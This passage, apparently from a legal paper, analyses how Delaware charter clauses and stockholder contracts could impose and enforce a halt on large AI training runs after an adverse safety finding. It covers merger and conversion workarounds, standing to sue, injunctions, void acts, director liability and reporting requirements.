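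A flat halt in the charter would stay in force regardless of who owned the trust's shares, but a class veto would pass to whoever acquired the Class S share, who might be an investor who wants to resume training. The charter should therefore allow the trust to transfer that share only to a successor with the same purpose.

Either document can also include an end date. A halt that expires in 2035 unless the parties or stockholders renew it may be easier for investors to accept, but anyone who wants to train can wait for it to lapse.

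### Ways around a halt

Some transactions leave the halt's wording untouched but allow the training to go ahead. The table lists what each document can do about them.

| Way around | Charter wording | Contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Can require the 85% and Class S votes | Can bind the surviving company |
| Conversion to another state's law | Can require the same votes | Can bind the converted company, but the new state's law may matter |
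| Sale of assets | Can restrict the sale, but not the buyer | Can bind a buyer who signs |
| Training in a subsidiary | Can require the developer to prevent it | Can do the same, and bind a subsidiary that signs |
| Training by a partner | Can stop the developer from helping | Can also bind a partner that signs |
| Training by an unrelated company | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it unless that company signs |

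#### Merger

The developer could form a new company with the same charter minus the halt, then merge into it. Under section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, the board approves a merger agreement and then, by default, a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. The founders and investors have enough votes for that, even if the old charter requires 85% to amend the halt.

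Delaware courts allow a merger to change charter terms without the vote that a charter amendment would require. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, the merger only has to satisfy the section on mergers. In *Warner* (1989), a charter gave preferred stockholders a vote on amendments that harmed them. The Court of Chancery held that they had no vote on a merger that changed their stock, because the clause covered only charter amendments.

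The wording was different in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). Avatex planned a merger in which it would disappear and its preferred stock would become common stock. Its charter gave some preferred stockholders a vote on any harmful amendment or repeal, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave them a vote on the merger, and advised future drafters to take the same approach.

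Drafters should not rely on "or otherwise" alone to cover a merger. In a 1992 case about FLS Holdings, the Court of Chancery held that a clause covering changes "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise" did not reach a merger.

Even the Avatex wording may not protect the halt if a reorganisation leaves the old charter in place. In 1999 UPS put its existing company under a new parent with a different charter. The Court of Chancery held that the old charter's supermajority rule did not apply, partly because the transaction left that charter unchanged. An AI developer could do the same and run its training in the new parent. The halt clause should therefore require the special votes for any reorganisation that creates a parent without the same halt.

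A vote requirement is safer than a ban on such mergers. Section 102(b)(4) expressly allows a charter to require a higher vote, but Strine left open in *Jones Apparel* whether a charter could remove the board's power to approve a merger.

A contractual halt is less exposed to this manoeuvre, because the surviving company in a merger generally takes on the obligations of the company that disappears. But a merger can convert the trust's shares into cash against the trust's wishes, which would end a halt that lasts only while the trust owns stock.

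#### Conversion to another state's law

A Delaware company can also convert to a company of another state, such as Nevada. Section 266 once required every stockholder's consent, which made conversion impractical for most public companies. Since 2022, the default requirement has been approval by a majority of the outstanding voting shares.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (2024) shows how easily a charter's protection can fail to cover a conversion. The Trade Desk's charter required a two-thirds vote to amend or repeal certain articles, and the charter it planned to adopt in Nevada was inconsistent with some of them. Jeff Green, the chief executive, controlled about 49% of the votes. He needed little more than one percentage point from other holders under a majority rule, but would have needed almost 18 under a two-thirds rule.

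Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that a majority vote was enough to approve the conversion, because the two-thirds clause covered amendments under section 242 but not conversions. The plaintiff argued that courts should look at the substance of the transaction, since the protected articles would stop applying either way. The court replied that companies and investors rely on formal rules, and that drafters had known for decades what words to use to extend such a clause.

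That reasoning is harsh on stockholders who took the two-thirds requirement at face value. It is easier to defend for a company writing a new halt, because its lawyers can avoid the problem with a few words. As an indication of timing, The Trade Desk scheduled its stockholder vote for 55 days after the board approved the move.

Under section 266(k), a charter restriction on mergers normally covers conversions too if the company was incorporated before August 2022. A similar rule applies to written agreements with stockholders that were in effect by 1 August 2022. Newer companies should restrict conversions expressly.

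*Maffei v. Palkon*, a Delaware Supreme Court decision of 4 February 2025, makes it less likely that the trust could rely on fiduciary duties to fill a gap in the wording. According to Morris James (2025), Tripadvisor's board had been told that stockholders would find it harder to sue directors under Nevada law. A stockholder with more than half the votes approved the move to Nevada. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Backs Controlling Stockholder, Board in Fight* reports that the vast majority of the minority stockholders voted against it.

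The Court of Chancery had applied entire fairness, a demanding test under which the defendants usually have to prove a transaction was fair. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and applied the deferential business judgment rule. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Business Judgment Rule to Clear Day Approval* explains that stricter review may still apply when a company moves to avoid pending or threatened litigation, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged such a motive.

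A court would therefore probably defer to a conversion made years before any adverse finding, while one that the board proposed after a finding, with the trust threatening to sue, would be easier to challenge. However, *Maffei* concerns how courts review the directors' decision, and does not excuse a company from a vote that its charter clearly requires.

A paragraph added to the draft halt could cover both mergers and conversions:

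> (g) The Corporation shall not amend or repeal this Article, adopt any provision inconsistent with it, or become, merge into or come under the control of an entity whose charter lacks it, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion, domestication or otherwise, without the votes of (i) at least 85% of the outstanding voting shares and (ii) the Class S share, voting separately.

The reference to an entity "whose charter lacks it" matters because the Trade Desk court did not treat the new Nevada charter as a version of the old Delaware one.

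A contractual halt would continue after a conversion, because section 266 preserves the company's obligations. But section 122(18) is a Delaware rule, and an opponent could argue that the new state's law does not let a contract restrict the board in this way. The contract could require the trust's consent to a conversion, or require the company to put the halt in its new charter first.

#### Selling the assets

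The developer might sell its computers and models to a new company owned by the same investors. Section 271 requires a stockholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, and the 80 million votes would again be enough by default.

A smaller transaction might need no vote. The developer could license a copy of its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and keep the original. It could also use its computers as security for a loan. Under the Delaware Code's *Mortgage or pledge of assets* (2025), a company can pledge its property without stockholder consent unless its charter requires that consent. If the developer then failed to repay, the lender might sell the computers to someone who would use them for the forbidden run.

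A charter can cover more transactions than section 271 does. In *Stream TV* (2022), a charter gave a class of stockholders a vote on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets or intellectual property. The Delaware Supreme Court treated that wording as broader than the statute. The developer's charter could likewise restrict licences, loans and transfers of model weights.

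The seller's charter does not bind the buyer. The charter should therefore forbid a transfer unless the recipient first signs a contract to observe the halt. Restricting every licence or loan would interfere with ordinary business, so the clause could apply only to transfers of the weights and equipment needed for large training runs.

#### Subsidiaries and partners

The draft halt bars "the Corporation" from starting or continuing a large run. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own charter and directors, so it could argue that the ban does not apply to it. The draft definition of a training run covers computation "wherever it takes place", but that phrase concerns where the computers are, not who operates them.

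The company could easily move the equipment to a wholly owned subsidiary, because section 271(c) of the Delaware Code requires no stockholder vote for such a transfer unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The same subsection treats the subsidiary's assets as the parent's. Potter Anderson's *Clarity or Confusion* traces that rule to a 2005 amendment that followed *Hollinger*, a case about a sale by a subsidiary. But the rule applies "for purposes of this section only", so the trust could not use it to extend a training halt to a subsidiary.

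Stockholder agreements already have wording for this problem. Several of Ken Moelis's vetoes covered the company and "any of its Subsidiaries or Controlled Affiliates". Goosehead's agreement said that the listed company "shall not permit" certain events, which suited a holding company whose business was in an entity below it. The developer's charter could combine the two approaches:

> (h) The Corporation shall not permit any entity it controls to carry out a Training Run that paragraph (a) would forbid the Corporation to carry out. While an Adverse Finding stands, the Corporation shall not supply model weights, software, computing power, staff or money to any other person for such a run.

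The first sentence requires the developer to use its control, for example by replacing a subsidiary's directors if they approve a training run. For extra protection, the developer could put the same halt in the subsidiary's own charter.

The second sentence deals with partners. If the developer owns 30% of a joint venture and cannot control its board, the developer's charter can only stop the developer from helping the venture train. A contract can bar the venture itself from training if the venture signs it. The best time to ask for that signature is when the developer provides its technology or money.

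If the partner already has the weights and enough computers, withdrawing help may come too late. Employees could also leave and start a new company with other investors. The developer could enforce the employees' confidentiality obligations, but neither its charter nor its contract with the trust would stop the new company from training its own model.

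## Who can enforce a halt, and what a court can order

Suppose the evaluator issues its adverse finding on 10 June 2028, and on 3 July the developer's directors vote four to three to start a training run anyway. The run will take 90 days on rented machines, cost $1 billion, and use 3 × 10²⁷ operations, three times the limit in the draft charter clause. At a steady pace, it would pass the limit on day 30. But the clause also bans a run that "is planned to use" more than the limit, so the breach starts on the first day if someone can prove the plan.

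Delaware keeps charters on file but does not check whether companies obey them, so someone has to sue to enforce a halt. The plaintiff has about three months to get a result.

### Who can sue over a charter clause

Any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to make the company obey its charter. The trust qualifies with its 1 million shares, and so would an employee with ten. The evaluator does not qualify because it owns no shares.

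Section 124 of the DGCL covers claims that a company did something beyond its powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* act. The general rule is that such an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. But the lack of power still counts in three kinds of lawsuit:

| Who sues | Whom they sue | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A stockholder | The company | An injunction, which is a court order forbidding the act |
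| The company, or stockholders on its behalf | Current or former directors and officers | Compensation for the company's loss |
| The state attorney general | The company | An injunction against unauthorised business, or the company's dissolution |

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's general account of American law also lists suits against directors and suits by the attorney general, so Delaware is not unusual in allowing these suits.

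Delaware courts separate direct suits, which stockholders bring for themselves, from derivative suits, which they bring for the company. To tell them apart, a court applying *Tooley* (2004) asks who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. The trust could bring a direct suit to stop the run, because the company is breaking the terms on which the trust holds its shares. A claim that the directors wasted $1 billion would be derivative, because the company lost the money and would get it back.

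To bring a derivative suit, the trust must also have owned shares when the wrong occurred, and it must either ask the board to sue or show that the board could not consider the request impartially. Four of the seven directors voted for the run and might have to pay damages for it, so the trust would have a good argument for not asking the board.

The developer could also sue its own directors, but it won't while those four control the board. Such a suit becomes realistic only if the stockholders elect a new board or the company goes bankrupt.

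Delaware's attorney general can act without owning shares and makes no money from the training run. The office has already taken an interest in how an AI company is governed, when it reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. But stockholders cannot make the office act. Dissolution would also be a strange way to enforce a halt, because the company would have to sell its models and computers, possibly to buyers with no halt in their charters.

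### Stopping the run before it finishes

The Court of Chancery can move quickly. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October. But a trial three months after 3 July would begin just after the training run had ended.

The trust would therefore need an interim order, and it could ask for a temporary one within days. It would have to show that it had a strong enough case, that it faced harm that money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed the cost to the developer. A plain ban and a written finding would strengthen its case. The developer would point out that it was losing about $11 million for every day the rented machines stood idle. The trust's best answer is that the stockholders accepted that cost when they adopted the clause.

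The trust could still fail for lack of money. The court's rules require anyone who obtains an interim order to post security, in case the order turns out to be wrong. Thirty idle days would cost the developer about $333 million, which a small trust could not cover. The judge can set a lower amount, but the trust should settle the question of security before any dispute. The company can agree in a side contract not to ask for security. A charter clause could include the same term, although a judge might not feel bound by it.

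### What it would mean for a training run to be "void"

In the 2026 Moelis decision, Traynor wrote that acts "specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" can be void, which may help the trust. The fuller passage, which Laster quotes in the Goosehead opinion, distinguishes acts beyond the company's own power, which are void, from acts beyond only the directors' authority.

The wording of the halt affects whether a breach is void or only voidable. *Michelson v. Duncan*, the 1979 precedent behind this distinction, described voidable acts as those "beyond the authority of management", as quoted by CLS Blue Sky Blog. If the charter said only that the directors may not authorise a large run, a breach would look voidable. The draft clause also states that "the Corporation shall not" start one, which gives the trust a much better argument that the run is void.

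The developer would argue that the run is only voidable, because it could have trained lawfully by amending the halt first. This argument is probably too broad. Companies can amend almost any charter ban, so if the possibility of amendment were enough to make a prohibited act merely voidable, acts that a charter prohibits would almost never be void, and Traynor's statement would have no effect.

The statement is also hard to reconcile with section 124, because Traynor treated a lack of corporate power as a reason to call an act void, and the section provides that a lack of power does not make an act invalid. Section 124 evidently did not abolish voidness, since it became law in 1967 and the Delaware Supreme Court still held stock rights void in *Waggoner* in 1990. But nobody can be confident how a court would combine the two rules in a case about a training run.

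A court can declare that a share never existed, because shares exist only in law, but it cannot declare the same of a training run that has physically used electricity and produced a file of model weights. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong points out that every crime and tort is in some sense ultra vires, because no company has legal authority to commit one. That lack of authority does not undo the injury when a company's lorry hits a cyclist.

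So the court would have to deal separately with the things surrounding the run:

| Part of the run | What the court could do |
|---|---|
| The board's vote | Declare it ineffective, so that officers cannot rely on it |
| Computation still to come | Order the company to stop |
| The contract for computing power | Set it aside under section 124, if the conditions below are met |
| Weights already produced | Forbid their use or transfer, or possibly order their deletion |

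Under section 124, the court may set aside the contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the lawsuit and setting it aside would be fair. It can also award the cloud provider compensation, but not for expected profits. If the provider had spent $120 million preparing the machines and expected to make $90 million, the court could award it the $120 million.

That is better than treating the contract as void from the start, which might let the developer refuse to pay for machines it had already used and so gain from its own breach. But protecting suppliers gives them less reason to read a customer's charter before renting that customer a data centre.

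The hardest question is what a court should do with the weights. An order that stops the run on day 60 would leave the developer with a model trained on 2 × 10²⁷ operations, already twice the limit. Deleting the model would destroy something the company paid about $667 million to make, and the evaluator might withdraw its finding a month later. A ban on using, releasing or transferring the model while the finding stands would fit the purpose of the halt better. The draft clause contains no such ban, so the developer should add one rather than leave it to a judge.

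#### Can the stockholders forgive the breach?

Treating the run as void would help the trust most if the developer tried to legalise it afterwards, because stockholders generally cannot ratify a void act. If the run is only voidable, the founders and investors might try to ratify it with their 80 million votes, even though they would need 85 million votes and the Class S share to repeal the halt.

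The trust could reply with a strong argument that forgiving a breach should not take fewer votes than removing the rule. But it would be safer for the charter to require the same votes for both.

Sections 204 and 205 of the DGCL also let companies, or the Court of Chancery, repair some defective acts, including void ones. Laster notes that someone must invoke these sections, and that they apply only to steps the company attempted. They are mainly used to fix paperwork mistakes, such as improperly authorised shares. A court should be reluctant to extend them to directors who knowingly ignored a ban.

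Adding the word "void" to the clause might not achieve much. In *CompoSecure* (2018), a company's founding agreement stated that certain unapproved actions "shall be void and of no force or effect", and the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that this wording would make a contract void with no way to cure it. But the company was a limited liability company, not a corporation, and the legislature has since made it possible to cure contracts that are void because of such wording.

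The trust's case is stronger if it rests on the ban itself rather than on the directors' bad motives. Traynor's definition of void acts also includes those contrary to basic principles of fiduciary law, but Laster doubts that bad faith still makes an act void, because the company has the power to take that act.

### What the directors risk personally

The four directors could face a derivative claim for the company's loss. Most large Delaware companies have a charter term under section 102(b)(7) that removes directors' liability for damages if they were merely careless. The term cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith or knowingly broke the law.

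A director who read the finding, understood the halt and voted for the run anyway would have trouble claiming good faith. In *Ryan v. Gifford* (2007), the Court of Chancery treated it as bad faith for directors to deliberately breach a stockholder-approved stock option plan and make false statements about the breach. A charter ban deserves at least as much respect as such a plan.

The case would be different if the engineers had told the board that the run would use 9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the limit. Directors who reasonably believed them would probably owe no damages. Officers have less protection, because a section 102(b)(7) term cannot shield them from claims by the company or on its behalf. An officer who miscounted could therefore face a greater risk of liability than the directors who approved the run.

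Proving a loss could be harder than proving bad faith. If a court stops the run on day 45, the company has spent about $500 million on an unfinished model. But if the run finishes and the model earns $3 billion, the directors will argue they made the company richer. Damages are a weak deterrent here because they are largest when the run fails.

#### Suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty

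If the developer is a public benefit corporation, the trust might also claim that the directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit, as section 365 requires. This separate claim is weaker than one under the charter halt, which applies whatever the directors' reasons. Directors satisfy the section 365 duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. They could say that they considered the danger and decided the public would gain more from the model.

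Section 367 also limits who can bring the balancing claim. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If the company is private, the trust's 1% is not enough, and the trust would need allies who own another million shares. If the company were listed, the trust could sue alone once its shares were worth $2 each. Members of the public cannot sue, even though the company exists partly for their benefit.

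### Suing on a side contract

If the halt is only in a contract with the trust, the trust can sue because it is a party. An outside investor cannot sue unless the parties intended the contract to give that investor rights.

Zeberkiewicz describes a case that shows how strictly courts can apply this rule. After Musk tried to abandon the Twitter purchase, Twitter stockholder Luigi Crispo sued to enforce the merger agreement. Musk then completed the purchase, and Crispo asked for his legal fees. The Court of Chancery refused because the agreement either gave him no rights or gave him rights he could not yet use.

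The evaluator could face both problems. If the trust wants the evaluator to be able to sue, the contract should name the evaluator as a beneficiary and state that its rights begin on the day it delivers an adverse finding. The evaluator could then sue to enforce the halt if the trustees became unwilling to do so.

#### Why damages are a poor remedy

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The trust loses no money when the developer trains a dangerous model, and its shares may even rise in value. The people the model endangers are not parties to the contract.

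Even if the trust could claim damages on the public's behalf, nobody could put a convincing dollar figure on the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is about what the training run costs. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $1 million. An expert witness could defend either number, so a court would probably award the trust a token sum.

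Crispo's case raised a similar difficulty. If Musk had walked away, Twitter's stockholders would have lost the premium he had offered for their shares, but the court suggested that Twitter could not claim that loss for them. The Delaware General Assembly responded in its 2024 act by letting merger agreements set "penalties or consequences" for a breach, including payment of the lost premium. The same act added section 122(18), but that section has no similar provision for contracts other than merger agreements.

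An agreed payment for breaking the halt would therefore have to pass the ordinary test. Courts enforce such a payment if the loss was hard to estimate and the amount was reasonable, but not if it is really a punishment. The loss from a forbidden training run is hard to estimate, but a $500 million payment to a trust that has lost nothing would still look like a punishment.

An investor is in a better position. Suppose it lends the developer $500 million because the developer has accepted a halt, and the contract makes the loan repayable at once if the developer breaks the halt. The investor would be asking for its own money back, and the developer would have to find $500 million in the middle of an expensive training run.

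#### An order to keep the promise

The trust wants specific performance, an order making the company do what it promised. Courts grant this remedy when money is not an adequate substitute, so the weakness of damages helps the trust. Delaware judges also give weight to a contract term in which both sides agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm. An order not to train is easier to supervise than an order to carry out a research programme.

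Jim An, a Stanford lecturer, questioned whether stockholders could get such orders under section 122(18). The section's last sentence applies the remedies of the contract's governing law to "any failure to perform or comply". Specific performance is an ordinary remedy in Delaware contract law, and the sentence does not exclude it. Zeberkiewicz adds that these agreements may also give a remedy for an "attempted breach", which suggests that the trust could seek an order before the machines start. An's doubt is reasonable because no court has decided the point, but the text favours the trust.

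The order would be against the company, since the directors are not parties to the contract. But directors or officers who knowingly make the company disobey it can be held in contempt of court and fined personally. That risk may deter a director who would otherwise let the company breach the contract and pay damages.

### When the directors say their duty is to keep training

The developer's best defence to the contract claim would be that its directors honestly believe the company must train, perhaps because a rival is about to take its customers. Older cases give this argument some support. In *McQuade* (1934), New York's highest court refused even to award damages for breach of a contract that restricted a board. Delaware's *Abercrombie* decision drew on that line of cases. In *ACE v. Capital Re* (1999), the Court of Chancery would not enforce a merger term that stopped directors from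 talking to another bidder, because the term kept them from using their judgment when the company most needed it.

Section 122(18) weakens the defence considerably, because the company must answer for a breach even if its directors chose it in good faith. If good faith were also a defence to a court order, the promise would bind the company only when its directors already wanted to keep it. A halt also differs from the term in *ACE*, which could have kept stockholders from hearing about a better offer for their shares. During a halt, the developer's stockholders can still learn everything and elect a new board.

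A judge could still refuse to order specific performance, because it depends on fairness and is never automatic. The developer would have its best chance of avoiding the order if circumstances had changed badly, for example if the evaluator had closed and nobody could withdraw the finding. If the evaluator is still operating and the finding is recent, a court should enforce the contract. The older cases may still apply to a promise made only to the evaluator, which falls outside section 122(18).

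A fiduciary exit like the one in the Goosehead settlement would change the case. Laster called the standard for that exit tight, so the developer would have to prove more than a sincere belief that training was a good idea. Without such a term, the trust can argue that the company knew how to ask for an exit and did not get one.

An investor might also join the case to oppose the order, arguing that the contract is invalid. The three-year limit on such challenges may help the trust. The trust could also draw on Laster's suggestion that people who buy shares in a public offering may have accepted the governance terms in force at the time.

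### Finding out in time, and wanting to sue

All of this assumes that the trust knows about the run. Anyone can read the charter's limits on the company, but reading them won't reveal a training run in a rented data centre. Four directors and a few dozen engineers could keep a 90-day run secret for most of its length.

Stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect company records under section 220 of the DGCL. Since 2025, the list of records they can inspect has included board minutes, papers given to the directors and any agreement made under section 122(18). A stockholder who suspects that a halt contract exists can therefore ask to see it. Server logs, which would be the best evidence of a forbidden run, are not on the list.

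Minutes can also be wrong. InvestmentNews' *Chicago pension funds win Delaware order over Paramount-Skydance merger files* (2026) reports that three members of a Paramount board committee left abruptly during merger negotiations, and that a magistrate found the formal minutes inaccurate about what had happened. The Court of Chancery ordered Paramount to hand over informal board materials in June 2026, nearly two years after the companies signed their merger agreement in July 2024. A training run would have finished long before the pension funds got their documents.

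The people who know most may also gain most from staying silent. If the new model adds $10 billion to the developer's value, the employees' 19 million shares gain $1.9 billion and the investors' 45 million gain $4.5 billion. The trust gains $100 million, which it could spend on safety work, so even its trustees might find reasons to wait.

If the halt is in the charter, one dissenting stockholder can sue to enforce it, and Delaware's fee rules make it easier to find a lawyer. In the Goosehead case, the plaintiff's lawyers were awarded $950,000 for 557 hours of work, while the plaintiff stood to receive up to $5,000. An employee with ten shares could sue without risking much on legal bills. If the halt is in the contract, enforcement depends on the trust and any beneficiary it has named.

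A cloud provider with its own halt clause has the quickest remedy, because it can switch off the machines without a court order. It can also see how much computing power the developer is using. But it is earning about $11 million a day from the training run, so it may prefer not to monitor that use closely.

The halt could require the developer to give the trust and the evaluator a monthly count of the operations in each large run, signed by a named officer. The July count would arrive in early August, with about two months of the run left. If the officer signed a false count, the developer would find it very hard to argue that the breach was an honest mistake.
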